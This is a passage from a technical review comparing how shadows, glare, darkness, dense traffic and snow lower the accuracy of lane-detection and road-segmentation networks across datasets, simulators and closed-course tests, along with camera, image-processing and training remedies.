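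Given these margins, shadow is easier than night for every network with a total of at least 76 in the comparisons by Wang and colleagues, Lee and colleagues and *PoseDriver*, always by more than 4 points. It is unclear whether dazzle light or night is harder. Several strong networks, including LATR and CondLSTR, score slightly higher in dazzle light than at night, while CLRerNet and all versions of GFSR score higher at night.

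A category's effect on the total score also depends on how many frames it contains. When each category's shortfall from a perfect score is weighted by its share of frames, the no-line, night and crowded frames account for about 84 per cent of GFSR's total shortfall, while shadow and dazzle light together account for less than 5 per cent. Finding every lane in every dazzle frame would raise a network's total by only about 0.4 points, roughly the difference between GFSR and CLRerNet. Researchers who tune their networks for the total therefore have little to gain from working on glare, however dangerous it is on the road.

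### What the categories contain

Frames labelled "dazzle light" may show low sun, oncoming headlights, or both. Pan and colleagues give an example image but do not define the category, and scoring code abbreviates it to "hlight", which could stand for headlight or highlight. A dazzle light score is therefore weak evidence about headlight glare in particular. The night category may also contain many frames with headlights.

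Each frame belongs to only one category, although the conditions overlap on the road. A night frame in a traffic jam with headlights shining into the lens could belong to any of three categories, but it lowers only the score of the one it is assigned to. If half of the night frames also showed dense traffic, and traffic lowered scores as much at night as by day, traffic would account for about 7 of the 17.7 points that separate night from normal driving. Darkness would then explain less of the gap than the category's name suggests.

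The normal category contains only the frames left after the difficult ones were sorted into other categories, so its score is high by construction and every gap to it looks large. GFSR scores 17.7 points lower at night than in normal driving, but only 4.9 points lower than its average over the whole test set.

### Arrows and crossings instead of lane lines

A test of other road markings gives nearly the opposite order. *CeyMo* (Jayasinghe, Hemachandra and colleagues, 2021) labels 11 kinds of road marking in 2,887 images, including five kinds of arrow, pedestrian crossings and bus-lane signs. It sorts the 788 test images into normal driving and five difficult categories, four of which have the same names as CULane categories. A detection counts as correct if its IoU with the labelled marking exceeds 0.3, a more lenient threshold than CULane's usual one.

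They tested two kinds of network. Mask R-CNN outlines each marking in the camera image, while SSD draws boxes around markings after software has converted the image to a view from above. The table gives the F1 score for the better version of each.

| Category | Test images | Mask R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 303 | 94.1 | 87.1 |
| Night | 110 | 91.5 | 84.9 |
| Dazzle light | 56 | 89.3 | 85.9 |
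| Rain | 136 | 89.1 | 81.9 |
| Shadow | 74 | 87.3 | 86.5 |
| Crowded | 109 | 85.8 | 82.5 |

For Mask R-CNN, dense traffic is the hardest of the five conditions, shadow is second and night is the easiest. For SSD, shadow is the easiest and lowers its score by only 0.6 points. Shadow ranks the same for the weaker version of each network, so this difference seems to come from the method rather than one unlucky training run. The view from above may help SSD separate an arrow from a long shadow, because both keep their true shape there. But the two networks differ in many other ways, and the experiment does not test this explanation.

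Night may be so much easier here than in CULane because the markings that matter are large and often close to the car, where the headlights light them well. CULane's lane lines extend far up the road, beyond the reach of dipped headlights. Traffic can hide a whole arrow, and the neighbouring lines don't show which way it pointed.

The CeyMo categories are even smaller than CULane's. If each image counts as one trial, Mask R-CNN's margins of error are about 5 points at night, 7 in crowded frames, and 8 in shadow and dazzle light. The easiest and hardest of the five conditions differ by 5.7 points. By this estimate, only the loss in dense traffic, 8.4 points from normal driving, is too large to be easily explained by chance.

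### Night compared with hills and junctions

OpenLane is a much larger dataset, with about 200,000 frames from Phoenix and San Francisco, and it labels every lane line in view, up to 24 per frame. Its six test scenarios are hills, curves, extreme weather, night, intersections, and places where lanes merge or split. None isolates shadow, glare or dense traffic, and recent work such as *HSDF-Lane* (2026) still reports results for the same six. OpenLane can therefore show how hard night is compared with difficult roads, but not compared with shadow or dense traffic.

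*PoseDriver* lists F1 by scenario for 13 networks at an IoU threshold of 0.3. The table shows three of these networks. The last is *PoseDriver*'s own keypoint-based lane detector with its largest backbone.

| Scenario | CondLaneNet-L | CondLSTR-L | Keypoint network with Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| All frames | 59.1 | 63.4 | 71.5 |
| Curves | 62.9 | 67.0 | 77.7 |
| Merges and splits | 52.3 | 65.8 | 70.7 |
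| Night | 51.0 | 57.3 | 69.2 |
| Hills | 62.1 | 62.2 | 66.8 |
| Extreme weather | 54.7 | 55.1 | 63.9 |
| Intersections | 55.7 | 58.5 | 61.2 |

Intersections are the worst scenario for 7 of the 13 networks, and night is the worst for only 2. CondLaneNet scores 8.1 points lower at night than on all frames, while the largest keypoint network scores 2.3 points lower. Size alone does not explain this difference, because a 30-million-parameter version of the keypoint network, smaller than either of these, loses only 2.6 points.

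That smaller version was also tested on CULane, where it scored 80.0 overall and 76.5 at night, a loss of 3.5 points. Its night score was 17.4 points below its score in CULane's normal category. Compared with the average frame, night is about as hard on Beijing's roads as on American ones. Most of the apparent difference between the two datasets arises because researchers compare night scores with different baselines.

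Hills are the hardest condition in three-dimensional detection, where networks also have to estimate the height of the road. *SC-Lane* (2025) reports F-scores of 54.6 on hills, 56.1 at intersections, 56.5 at night, 58.1 in extreme weather and 70.7 on curves. Night is again near the middle. Curves are the easiest of these conditions, although they are among the hardest categories in CULane, which has only about 420 curve frames and mostly straight training roads.

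### Conditions that the network has never met

In all of the tests above, the networks trained on the same kinds of conditions they were tested on. Ortegon-Sarmiento, Kelouwani and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Performance Effects of Neural Networks Applied to Lane Recognition*, instead tested networks in conditions they had not trained on. They replaced the final layers of six image-recognition networks so that each predicted seven points on each of the two lines of the car's own lane. The networks trained on 2,450 daytime frames of American highways from TuSimple. The researchers then tested them on roads in Quebec, using 100 images for each difficult condition from a camera on the bonnet of an electric car. Accuracy is the share of predicted points close enough to the label.

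| Condition | Average accuracy of the six networks |
|---|---|
| Daytime, normal | 88.7% |
| Daytime, light snow | 64.8% |
| Daytime, moderate snow | 62.6% |
| Night, no snow | 48.6% |
| Occluded or shaded road | 32.8% |
| Night with snow | 14.0% |

The normal daytime images came from TuSimple and all the others from the Quebec camera, so each loss also reflects a change of camera, country and road. If snow did not make the task easier, that change accounts for at most about 24 points, the loss in light snow. The loss at night was 40 points, so at least 16 of those must come from darkness or from the lack of night images in training.

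The researchers also describe the occluded category as covering both shadows and occlusions, which drivers meet separately. They found that the networks mistook pavement defects and the shadows of roadside objects for lane lines. All six networks did worse on this category than on plain night images, but the results don't show how much of the difficulty comes from shadows.

Accuracy on clear days did not predict accuracy in other conditions. NASNet was the most accurate of the six networks in normal daytime driving, at 92.1 per cent, but the least accurate at night (40.4) and on occluded roads (23.4). AlexNet, the least accurate by day at 84.6 per cent, scored 51.4 at night. Networks trained only by day also failed badly at night on ACDC, and both tests measure how unfamiliar the conditions were to the networks as much as how difficult they are. CULane's smaller drops are a better guide for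 a system trained on these conditions, and the Quebec drops for one that encounters them for the first time.

### Where the rankings agree

The next table puts the results in order, with the hardest condition first. It leaves out conditions that only one dataset covers.

| Test | Order from hardest to easiest |
|---|---|
| CULane, GFSR | Glare and night about level, dense traffic, shadow |
| CeyMo, Mask R-CNN | Dense traffic, shadow, glare, night |
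| CeyMo, SSD | Dense traffic, night, glare, shadow |
| Quebec, six networks | Occlusion and shadow together, night |

Dense traffic has the most consistent effect, lowering accuracy by 5 to 14 points from normal driving in the CULane and CeyMo results above. The CULane samples are large enough to rule out chance. Night lowers accuracy in every test, by 2 to 40 points depending on the baseline, the kind of marking and whether the network trained on night images. Shadow's rank varies. It is the easiest of the four conditions on CULane and the second hardest for one kind of network on CeyMo. The order differs again in simulated scenes, where *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* found shadow more harmful than traffic obstruction for all four detectors it compared.

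Missing lane paint and complicated road layouts often reduce accuracy more than shadows, glare or dense traffic do. Models score more than 20 points lower on CULane's no-line frames than on its glare frames, and on OpenLane they most often score worst at intersections. A vehicle that handles headlight glare well can still lose its lane at an unmarked junction in good light.

The worst result in these tests came from night and snow together. In Quebec, night alone lowered the score by 40 points and moderate snow by day lowered it by 26, but night with snow lowered it by 75, more than the sum of 66. That sum counts the change of camera twice, so the true excess is probably larger, unless the night images also had deeper snow. Darkness and snow both reduce contrast, and a line that is visible under one of them may disappear under both. CULane gives each frame only one label, so the same calculation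 isn't possible for glare and dense traffic, which usually occur together on busy roads at night.

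## What happens when one condition changes and the rest stays fixed?

Recorded frames with and without a shadow also differ in many other ways, such as the road, the traffic, the paint and the time of day. Wang and colleagues note in their evaluation of production cars that several difficulties often occur at once. A simulator can render the same stretch of road with and without the shadow, so the difference in score comes from the shadow. In the largest test of this kind, shadows and reflections harmed lane detectors about equally, and both did much more harm than traffic, whereas on CULane's recorded roads traffic is harder than shadow.

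Careful recording can keep some conditions fixed while one changes. For ACDC, Sakaridis and colleagues recorded each difficult condition separately, for example fog by day without rain, and used GPS positions to match each frame with its counterpart from a clear-day drive. *Sun Off, Lights On* (2024) uses 1,003 labelled daytime images that the same camera recorded in the same places as the night images. But the cars and pedestrians still differ between the two drives, and researchers cannot choose the length of a shadow or the distance of an oncoming car.

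### The LanEvil++ test

*Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* describes LanEvil++, a test from July 2026 built in the open-source driving simulator CARLA. It has 94 three-dimensional scenes and 14 effects in four groups, each at five levels of severity. The researchers chose the effects partly from American and British crash records, which list shadows, dazzling reflections and blocked views among the causes of accidents.

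| Group | Effects | Test images without the effect | Test images with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road damage | Cracks, repairs, tyre marks, guard rails | 2,600 | 2,600 |
| Traffic obstruction | Pedestrians, vehicles, bicycles | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Shadow | Street lamps, fences, railings, wires | 2,051 | 6,441 |
| Reflection | Sunlight, street lamps, vehicles | 4,600 | 17,000 |

Each effect has an unchanged scene and one to ten altered versions of it, with 50 to 300 frames each. The road damage versions have a different road surface or added guard rails. The traffic versions add road users to an empty road, and the shadow versions vary the brightness and angle of the light.

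The researchers trained seven lane detectors on 40,000 simulated images that contained none of the effects. The detectors cover every lane representation described in the first section. They were scored by TuSimple's point accuracy and by an F1 based on TuSimple's 85 per cent rule. This F1 is not comparable with CULane's.

### Are shadows the worst?

The table gives the average loss over the seven detectors, in percentage points.

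| Group | Loss in point accuracy | Loss in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow | 7.20 | 12.80 |
| Reflection | 6.95 | 13.39 |
| Traffic obstruction | 2.96 | 7.20 |
| Road damage | 2.59 | 3.92 |

The paper calls shadows the most disruptive effect, which is true for accuracy but not for F1. Five of the seven detectors lost more to reflection than to shadow on both measures. Shadow caused the larger average accuracy loss only because of BezierLaneNet, a curve method, which lost 9.5 points to shadow and 5.9 to reflection. Without it, the average accuracy loss is 7.1 points for reflection and 6.8 for shadow.

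Accuracy and F1 can disagree because F1 counts a lane as found only if its share of correct points reaches a threshold. Suppose a network finds four lanes, each with 90 per cent of its points correct. If every lane falls to 80 per cent, average accuracy drops by 10 points and all four lanes count as missed. If only one lane falls to 50 per cent, average accuracy also drops by 10 points, but only that lane counts as missed. Reflections may therefore cause smaller errors on more lanes, though this cannot be confirmed from the averages alone.

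The comparison between groups is also less controlled than the comparison within a group, because each group uses different roads. Before any shadows or reflections were added, the detectors averaged 83.8 per cent accuracy on the shadow scenes and 79.9 per cent on the reflection scenes. Relative to these starting scores, accuracy fell by 8.6 per cent with shadows and 8.7 per cent with reflections. The evidence supports the conclusion that shadows and reflections are about equally harmful in this simulator, but not that shadows are worst.

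Both are clearly worse than the simulated traffic, but this partly reflects the design of the test. The researchers set the five levels separately for each effect, so a level-three shadow is not necessarily as severe as level-three traffic. Two of the three traffic effects are pedestrians and bicycles, which hide much less paint than a lorry does. The ranking could change if the traffic scenes contained a queue of lorries.

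### Stronger effects and pairs of effects

The severity of an effect mattered more than its type. At the mildest level, the detectors lost an average of 2.51 points of accuracy and 6.94 points of F1. At the most severe level, they lost 19.07 points of accuracy and 33.89 points of F1.

Over all images, accuracy fell by an average of 5.27 points. If the most severe level had carried a fifth of the weight, and the other levels had reduced accuracy at least as much as the mildest did, the average loss would have been at least 5.8 points. The most severe images therefore seem to carry less than a fifth of the weight, so the overall averages mainly reflect mild effects and are a poor guide to the worst cases.

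A small pilot combined two effects in the same scene, with 100 images for each pair of effects. The next table compares the results for one detector, GANet, with the performance it lost under each effect alone in the main test.

| Pair | First effect alone | Second effect alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road damage and traffic | 4.0 | 4.2 | 8.6 |
| Road damage and shadow | 4.0 | 9.6 | 9.1 |
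| Road damage and reflection | 4.0 | 10.0 | 8.3 |
| Traffic and shadow | 4.2 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| Traffic and reflection | 4.2 | 10.0 | 8.8 |
| Shadow and reflection | 9.6 | 10.0 | 9.2 |

GANet's average loss rose from 7.5 points with one effect to 8.9 with two, and the paper concludes that combining effects makes errors only moderately worse. But in five of the six pairs, GANet lost less under both effects together than under the worse one alone. A second effect is unlikely to make lane detection easier, so the pilot's images probably had easier roads or milder effects than the main test's. The pilot therefore can't show whether losses add up. In the Quebec test described in the previous section, night and snow together caused a larger loss than the sum of their separate losses.

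### Driving models that answer questions

The paper also tested four vision-language models for driving, which take a short video and a written question and reply in text. The test used 465 clips without an effect and 1,131 with one. The questions covered the scene, its objects and lanes, how road users were moving and what the car should do. A language model drafted the questions and answers, people corrected them, and another language model graded the replies out of 100.

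Traffic obstruction lowered these models' scores the most and shadow the least, while the order was reversed for lane detectors measured by accuracy. The average losses calculated from the four models' published scores were 3.3 points for traffic, 2.9 for reflection, 1.2 for road damage and 0.6 for shadow. The paper's text gives 3.5 for traffic, which does not change the order.

The difference in tasks is a simpler explanation than the researchers' suggestion that these models attend to different parts of the image. A lane detector has to place a line within 20 pixels of its true position, and a false edge beside the line can push it outside that limit. A question about whether the car ahead is braking has the same answer with or without a fence's shadow on the road, but a pedestrian blocking the camera's view of that car can hide the evidence. The small loss under shadow is therefore not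 good evidence that these models would steer well in shadow.

### From wrong lines to wrong steering

To test whether the errors affect driving, the researchers ran openpilot in eight of the simulated scenes, two from each group. They repeated each run five times, with a speed limit of 45 miles per hour. A run counted as a failure if the car moved more than 0.285 metres sideways within 2.5 seconds. That is a third of the 0.85 metres a car in the middle of its lane has to spare, so some of these failures would have left the car in its lane.

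In the road damage scenes, openpilot exceeded this limit in runs started from 92 per cent of the frames. In one scene, it followed tyre marks and hit a wall. Road damage affected the lane detectors least of all the groups, so average detection scores predicted steering poorly here. The two scenes may contain unusually misleading damage. Each run also started only 5 to 10 metres before the effect, which gave openpilot few clean frames to use.

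LMDrive, which uses a vision-language model to drive, failed in 77.5 per cent of cases with an effect and 11.25 per cent of cases on undamaged, evenly lit roads. This comparison makes the result stronger evidence than the openpilot figure. In one scene, the shadow of a railing led LMDrive to drive into the roadside.

An earlier version of the benchmark, *LanEvil* (2024), also tested Baidu's driving software, Apollo. Apollo stops when it meets a lane line across its path, and it did so in six of the eight scenes. Stopping is safer than hitting a wall, but on a motorway it can cause a rear-end collision.

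The researchers then built four of the simulated routes on a tabletop and drove small robots along them. They made shadows with adjustable lamps and imitated road damage with textured patches. The two-wheeled JetBot steered with LaneATT, the anchor network from the section on traffic, and the four-wheeled LIMO used vision-language models. Each robot made ten runs per route, and a run succeeded if the robot finished without a collision.

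| Robot | Runs completed without effects | Runs completed with effects |
|---|---|---|
| JetBot, lane detector | 32 of 40 (80%) | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| LIMO, vision-language models | 23 of 40 (57.5%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |

The drops are too large to be due to chance. Shadow obscured features that LIMO's models relied on, and the models gave plausible but wrong commands, even though shadow had barely lowered question-answering scores.

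But the robots are much cruder than cars. JetBot chose between turning left, turning right and going straight every half second, so a modest error in the lane centre could change the command completely. Wang and colleagues found that the planning software in some production cars limited the effect of bad detections by correcting wrong lane lines or relying only on those detected with high confidence. The robot tests show that false lines can cause collisions, but not how often they would do so in a car.

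### How far the simulator can be trusted

Simulation is cheap, repeatable and safe. Yang and colleagues note that it can also reproduce rare conditions that are hard to stage on a road. But a network might respond differently to rendered light than to real light.

One of several checks of the simulator's realism compared LaneATT's scores on CULane after different training. The model reached an F1 of 69.3 when trained on simulated images and 76.7 when trained on CULane itself. Further training on 100 real images raised the first score to 74.0. The small gap shows that the simulator's ordinary roads look realistic enough for training. It doesn't show whether the simulated shadows are realistic, because the simulated training images contained no shadows, reflections or other effects being tested.

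Networks trained on real roads had F1 scores between 48 and 58 on the simulated images of LanEvil++, and further training on simulated images raised the scores by 9 to 15 points. Unfamiliarity with the simulator's images therefore lowered F1 by about as much as a shadow or a reflection did.

In another check, 100 people rated the simulated images 3.89 out of 5 for naturalness and real ones 3.98. People may not notice a shadow edge that is a few pixels too sharp, but the earlier section on shadows showed that this affects a network's filters. LaneATT's accuracy was 71.1 per cent in the simulator and 69.6 per cent on the tabletop, but this compares the simulated road with a model road, not a full-sized one.

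*LanEvil* provides the best check. It recorded repeated drives along the same highways and city routes with a fixed camera, then matched 1,400 frames showing the 14 effects with normal frames. It tested a LaneATT model trained on TuSimple.

| Group | Loss in accuracy on real images, one detector | Loss in the simulator, average of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow | 13.6 | 7.2 |
| Reflection | 12.8 | 7.0 |
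| Traffic obstruction | 8.6 | 3.0 |
| Road damage | 7.5 | 2.6 |

The real losses rank in the same order as the simulated ones, which supports the simulation, but they are about twice as large for shadow and reflection and nearly three times as large for the other two groups. Some of the difference may come from the new camera and roads, or from choosing frames in which the effect was obvious. Shadow and reflection are again less than a point apart.

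A more serious limit is that the networks were trained without any of the effects. Ordinary driving data contain plenty of traffic and many shadows, so a production network has been trained on both. LanEvil++, like the Quebec test, therefore partly measures performance on unfamiliar conditions. LanEvil++ recovered part of the lost performance by adding difficult image regions to the training set.

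The results also provide little evidence about headlight glare. The three reflection effects are sunlight on the road, street lamps on wet asphalt and light reflected off vehicles, and none reproduces an oncoming headlight shining into the lens. Changing the light or wetting the road can also alter the contrast of all the paint in view, so even a simulated effect may change more than one thing at a time.

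### Controlled tests with real cameras

Tests on closed roads avoid the problem of rendered light, and some contradict the assumption that darkness itself makes lane lines hard to detect. *Assessing Pavement Markings for Automated Vehicle Readiness* (Pike, Shirinzad and colleagues, 2024) reports tests on a Texas course with 10-foot dashes and gaps of 30 or 40 feet. The tests used CULane's rule at the usual threshold to score lane detection.

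| Gap between dashes | F1 by day | F1 at night |
|---|---|---|
| 30 feet | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| 40 feet | 0.66 | 0.73 |

Detection was better at night with both spacings. F1 was almost the same with high beams (0.79) and low beams (0.80). The most reflective markings reflected about 13 times as much headlight light as the least reflective ones, but their F1 at night was only 4 points higher.

A second system gave a similar result on a Minnesota highway. The test used a Mobileye driver assistance camera and excluded every run in which other vehicles interfered with the view. The camera tracked the lines to between 83 and 99 metres, and about 2 metres farther at night than by day. Only one stretch, with old and dull paint, had a shorter range at night, a difference within the margin of error.

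On an empty road, a car's own headlights can light the paint well enough for a camera. Much of the large night losses on CULane probably comes from other things that accompany darkness in a city, such as oncoming headlights, reflections and worn paint. But the American tests used fairly good markings on straight roads, so darkness alone may still cause failures elsewhere.

Low sun did much more harm than darkness or rain in one earlier study that Pike and colleagues review. Lane departure warning systems worked on main roads 99 per cent of the time by day and at night, 92 per cent on rainy nights, and 50 per cent with extreme sun ahead. Another study they review found that sun glare reduced detection confidence more than any other factor it tested.

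The effect of a single condition is harder to isolate on open roads. MnDOT's *Pavement markings to support automated vehicles* (2025) describes runs outside Houston with and without sun glare. In Pike and colleagues' results, white dashes followed by black ones had an F1 score of 0.88 driving west and 0.66 driving east, while white dashes with a black border scored 0.62 and 0.60. If glare in one direction were the only cause, both patterns' scores should have dropped noticeably, so differences between the stretches of road probably played a part.

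Biermeier, Kemper and colleagues (2025), in *Machine detectability of road markings analysed with classical image processing techniques*, filmed the same nine 100-metre stretches of a German motorway by day and at night, on dry and on damp or wet surfaces. They measured the contrast and edge strength of the markings in the images rather than running a neural network. At night, the amount of headlight a marking reflected consistently predicted how detectable it was, but by day the standard measure of a marking's visibility was not a reliable predictor.

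The study excluded most of what makes shadow, glare and traffic difficult, which makes the effect of the paint easier to measure but leaves the three conditions untested. Both daytime drives took place under an overcast sky, so the sun cast no sharp shadows. At night, the researchers adjusted their speed to keep other cars away, and a barrier and the distance to the opposite lanes limited oncoming light.

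A few experiments have added headlights deliberately. Pike, Clear and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of the Wet Retroreflectivity and Luminance of Pavement Markings*, placed white and yellow markings in a rain tunnel at night and measured a Mobileye system's detection confidence with and without glare from vehicle headlights. Detection depended on a combination of how much headlight the markings reflected back when wet and how bright they looked in diffuse light. Under glare, the same combination explained any differences between markings. The experiment is close to the parked-car test suggested in the section on headlights, but it rained throughout, so the results apply only to wet markings.

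*Visibility of various road markings for machine vision* describes laboratory tests of eight marking materials with cameras and lidar in rain, in fog and with simulated glare from an oncoming vehicle. Burghardt, Chistov and colleagues (2023) moved to a field test in *Visibility of flat line and structured road markings for machine vision* and identified wet nights and oncoming glare as particularly difficult. These experiments compare marking materials, whereas LanEvil++ compares networks on the same scenes. No controlled test has yet compared several modern networks under real headlights.

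There is even less controlled evidence on real cast shadows. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* reports a miniature test in which a comma device mistook strips of light for lane lines sooner when the strips were brighter. The closest equivalent for traffic is the experiment in which Agrawal and colleagues pasted vehicles into real frames and left everything else unchanged. Yang and colleagues cite a hybrid method that connects a real camera and a lane segmentation algorithm to a detailed simulation of the car. Researchers have used it for rain and fog, and could use it to test how a car steers when a real shadow or headlight misleads its camera.

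## How much do better models and other sensors help?

Better models have helped most against darkness. In 2021, a strong network trained only on daytime streets scored 20.6 per cent on ACDC's night images. By 2025, a network that added a large pretrained model to the same daytime training scored 70.6 per cent. On a different night test, adding depth measurements raised road segmentation scores by two to three points. There is much less evidence on shadows and headlight glare. Once a pixel is saturated, later processing cannot recover its detail, so remedies for glare have to begin in the camera.

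### Changes to the camera

A high-dynamic-range camera combines a long exposure for dark areas with a short one for bright areas. In the earlier night example, capturing both the headlight and the asphalt required a dynamic range of 120 decibels, and the camera had 70. The missing 50 decibels are a factor of about 316, so a long exposure of 10 milliseconds needs a short one of about 0.03 milliseconds. Many cameras take the exposures one after another, so the scene moves between them. Two cars approaching each other, each at 25 metres per second, get half a metre closer in 10 milliseconds, which can double the edges in the merged image. *AdaptiveAE* (2025) describes a network that uses each image to choose the next exposure, balancing motion blur against noise.

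In *Enhanced Road Lane Detection Facing Sun Glare*, Moumene and Benkedadra (2021) merged three exposures with a tiny neural network and tested the method on 2,413 frames from a car driving towards the sun. A classical line detector found 5 per cent of the lane lines with automatic exposure and 67 per cent with the merged images, while the share of false detections fell from 35 to 11 per cent. The gain for a modern network would probably be smaller, because classical detectors only look for bright bands on dark tarmac. Merging also took about 150 milliseconds per frame, three times the interval between frames at 20 frames per second.

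Single-shot sensors avoid the delay between exposures. Some have a large and a small light-sensitive area in each pixel, and the small one needs much more light to saturate. Liu, Shah and Wandell (2024), in *ISETHDR*, simulated two single-shot designs for tunnels and night driving, and released the software and labelled scenes.

Very short exposures can miss LED lamps, many of which pulse on and off. If a lamp lights up for 2 milliseconds in every 10, a 0.03-millisecond exposure misses it about four times out of five, so the headlight or traffic light disappears from most frames. To catch part of every pulse, the exposure has to last longer than the 8-millisecond gap. An ordinary pixel would saturate in that time, but a small, less sensitive one may not.

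Exposure control determines which part of the scene the camera records well. Automatic exposure commonly aims for a mid-grey average over the whole frame. *Optimize-at-Capture* (2026), which measures drivers' heart rates by camera, found that the dark roof and rear seats made the camera lengthen its exposure until the driver's face saturated. The opposite can happen on the road. If the sky fills half the image and is nine times as bright as the road in the other half, the average is five times the road's brightness, and the road ends up at about level 25 out of 255 instead of 128. Setting the exposure from the road alone would fix this, but the sky would saturate, possibly along with a traffic light in front of it. At night, the same method would keep the lane paint visible but enlarge the saturated patch around each headlight.

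*Pixel-wise Exposure for Highly Robust In-Vehicle Remote-PPG* (2026) notes that newer methods for robots and cars adjust exposure to preserve edges or to match several cameras, but still set one exposure per camera at each instant. At 20 frames per second, exposure time also cannot exceed 50 milliseconds.

Lens coatings reduce ghost images. An uncoated glass surface reflects about 4 per cent of the light, and a ghost needs two reflections, so it carries about 0.16 per cent of the lamp's light. If a coating cuts each reflection to 0.5 per cent, the ghost becomes 64 times weaker. In the earlier example, the headlight had a luminance of 100,000 candela per square metre. If its ghost spreads over 1,000 times the lamp's area, an uncoated lens adds 0.16 candela per square metre, which is more than the luminance of the asphalt, while a coated lens adds 0.0025. Coatings cannot prevent scattering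 from dirt or water on the windscreen.

### Processing the image before segmentation

Brightening a dark image multiplies signal and noise by the same factor. If brightness is doubled, the worn lane line that was 10 photons brighter than the road, with a random variation of 8, becomes 20 units brighter with a variation of 16. Processing can also smooth away thin details. Both effects may help explain why brightening the Dark Zurich images made them clearer to people but lowered the scores.

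*A review of advancements in low-light image enhancement using deep learning* (2025) finds the same disconnect across many methods. One made images look much better but improved classification by only 2.85 per cent and object detection by 2.39 per cent. *Recognition-Oriented Low-Light Image Enhancement based on Global and Pixelwise Optimization* (2025) reports the reverse. Its software corrected images to suit a particular recognition network, which gave them a green tint for segmentation and purple blotches for estimating body poses. The images looked wrong to people, but the networks did better with them than with images from other methods. The colour patterns did not persist when the researchers changed the recognition network, so a car maker might have to retrain the correction for each new model.

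Image enhancement can also help an unchanged network. *DARD* (2026) raised the mIoU of SegFormer, a common segmentation network, from 18.8 to 27.3 per cent on dark photographs. But the photographs had no hand-drawn labels, so *DARD* used SegFormer's output on well-lit versions of the same images as the ground truth. The score therefore measures how closely enhancement restores the network's well-lit output, including its mistakes.

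It is safer to train the correction and the recognition network together. The traffic sign detector in *Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning* (2025) includes a small module of about 49,000 weights that sets brightness, gamma and sharpening for each image. Training adjusts these weights to reduce detection errors, and a penalty discourages changes that don't help.

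Headlights make this harder, because brightening the road also brightens the glare. *WTEFNet* (2025) therefore combines brightening with suppression of overexposed areas, but notes that some areas often stay too dark or too bright. Software that removes flare has to estimate what lay behind it. *PaniCar* (2025) tested four such methods on driving images with flashing emergency lights and found that their performance and processing delay hindered real-time use. Unrealistic training data may also limit these methods, since artificial flares do not accurately reproduce the paths of light inside a real lens, according to *Disentangle Nighttime Lens Flares* (2025). Better tests are becoming possible with *DarkDriving* (2026), which provides day and night photographs from a closed test field, aligned to within centimetres. They cover vehicle detection but not lane lines.

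*LiDSeg* uses image restoration only in training. A side branch learns to remove artificial fog from street scenes and passes its features to the segmentation network. In the car, the branch still supplies features but does not redraw the image. One small network scored 56.0 per cent on ACDC's validation images by itself, 67.0 with the side branch but no restoration training, and 73.6 with both, so restoration training added 6.6 points beyond the effect of a larger network. On an embedded computer suited to vehicles, the branch slowed another small network from 350 to 205 frames per second, still far faster than a camera recording 20 frames per second needs.

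### Training for night and for misleading patterns

Labelling night images is slow and error-prone, so many researchers adapt a daytime network using unlabelled night images. A typical method keeps two copies of the network, a teacher and a student. The teacher labels the night images, and the student trains on them along with correctly labelled daytime images. The teacher's weights are a slow-moving average of the student's, which makes the labels more stable. The student also trains on night images with patches blanked out, where it must infer the missing parts from their surroundings. However, the student can learn the teacher's mistakes.

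DAFormer, a method of this kind, scored 53.8 per cent on Dark Zurich's test images, compared with 42.5 for the 2020 method that used twilight as an intermediate step. But adaptation may help less at night than in fog. *CoPT* (2025), which used text descriptions of the classes to guide training, scored 3.6 points higher than an earlier method, MIC, in fog but almost no higher at night. A possible reason, according to the paper, is that fog changes a whole object fairly evenly, whereas lamps at night light one part and leave another black.

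Training on night images doesn't teach a network to handle the shadows of railings. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* proposes hard-example mixing for such shadows. The method collects images on which a lane detector scores below average. It then uses an attention map, which marks the areas that most influence the detector's output, to find misleading regions away from the true lanes. It pastes high-attention regions into low-attention areas of other training images, and low-attention regions into high-attention areas. The detector learns from these mixed images that the misleading patterns can appear without a lane line.

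In the simulator, mixing raised the accuracy of two detectors, LaneATT and UFLD, by 4.23 points on average. Other methods, such as random colour changes, blanking out patches and blending whole images, raised it by 1.24 points. The two detectors had lost 5.3 and 4.4 points to the simulated effects, so mixing recovered most of the loss. But if the pasted regions resemble the shadows and reflections in the test, part of the gain comes from the detectors having seen similar ones in training. Mixing was also not tested on real roads, where further training on simulated images lowered LaneATT's F1 by 0.5 to 1.4 points. Car makers would probably do better to paste in difficult regions taken from their own footage.

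### Large pretrained networks

A large pretrained vision network learns general image features from millions of photographs before being trained for a particular task. *Rein++* (2025) freezes such a network's weights and trains a small addition that adjusts the features after each layer. For the pretrained network DINOv2-Large, the addition has 3 million weights and the frozen network has 304 million.

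The table compares mIoU on ACDC's test images. The first two networks were trained on daytime Cityscapes images, and the last two on labelled ACDC images from all four conditions.

| Network | Labels from | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HGFormer | Cityscapes | 69.9 | 72.0 | 68.6 | 52.7 |
| Rein++ (2025) | Cityscapes | 76.4 | 78.2 | 79.5 | 70.6 |
| HRNet (2021) | ACDC | 74.7 | 77.7 | 76.3 | 65.3 |
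| LiDSeg, largest version (2026) | ACDC | 74.0 | 78.6 | 77.2 | 64.6 |

Rein++ scored 18 points higher than HGFormer at night and 6 to 11 points higher in the other conditions. It also scored 5 points higher at night than HRNet, which was trained on labelled night images. LiDSeg's scores of 54.9 to 56.0, given in the section on headlights, are for validation images. On the test images, its largest version nearly matches HRNet with about 40 per cent of the computation.

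*LiDSeg* offers a reason why night remains the hardest condition. Fog, rain and snow change the red, green and blue channels together, with a correlation above 0.8, but at night the correlation is only about 0.5. Corrections that adjust a whole channel uniformly therefore work poorly on night images.

Most of the Rein++ result comes from the pretrained features. On ACDC's validation images, a frozen DINOv2-Large with only a new decoder scored 71.5 per cent, and Rein++'s small addition raised that to 71.9. Retraining all 304 million weights gave 68.9, probably because it overwrote useful features. The pretraining photographs almost certainly include night streets, so dark scenes are no longer new to these networks.

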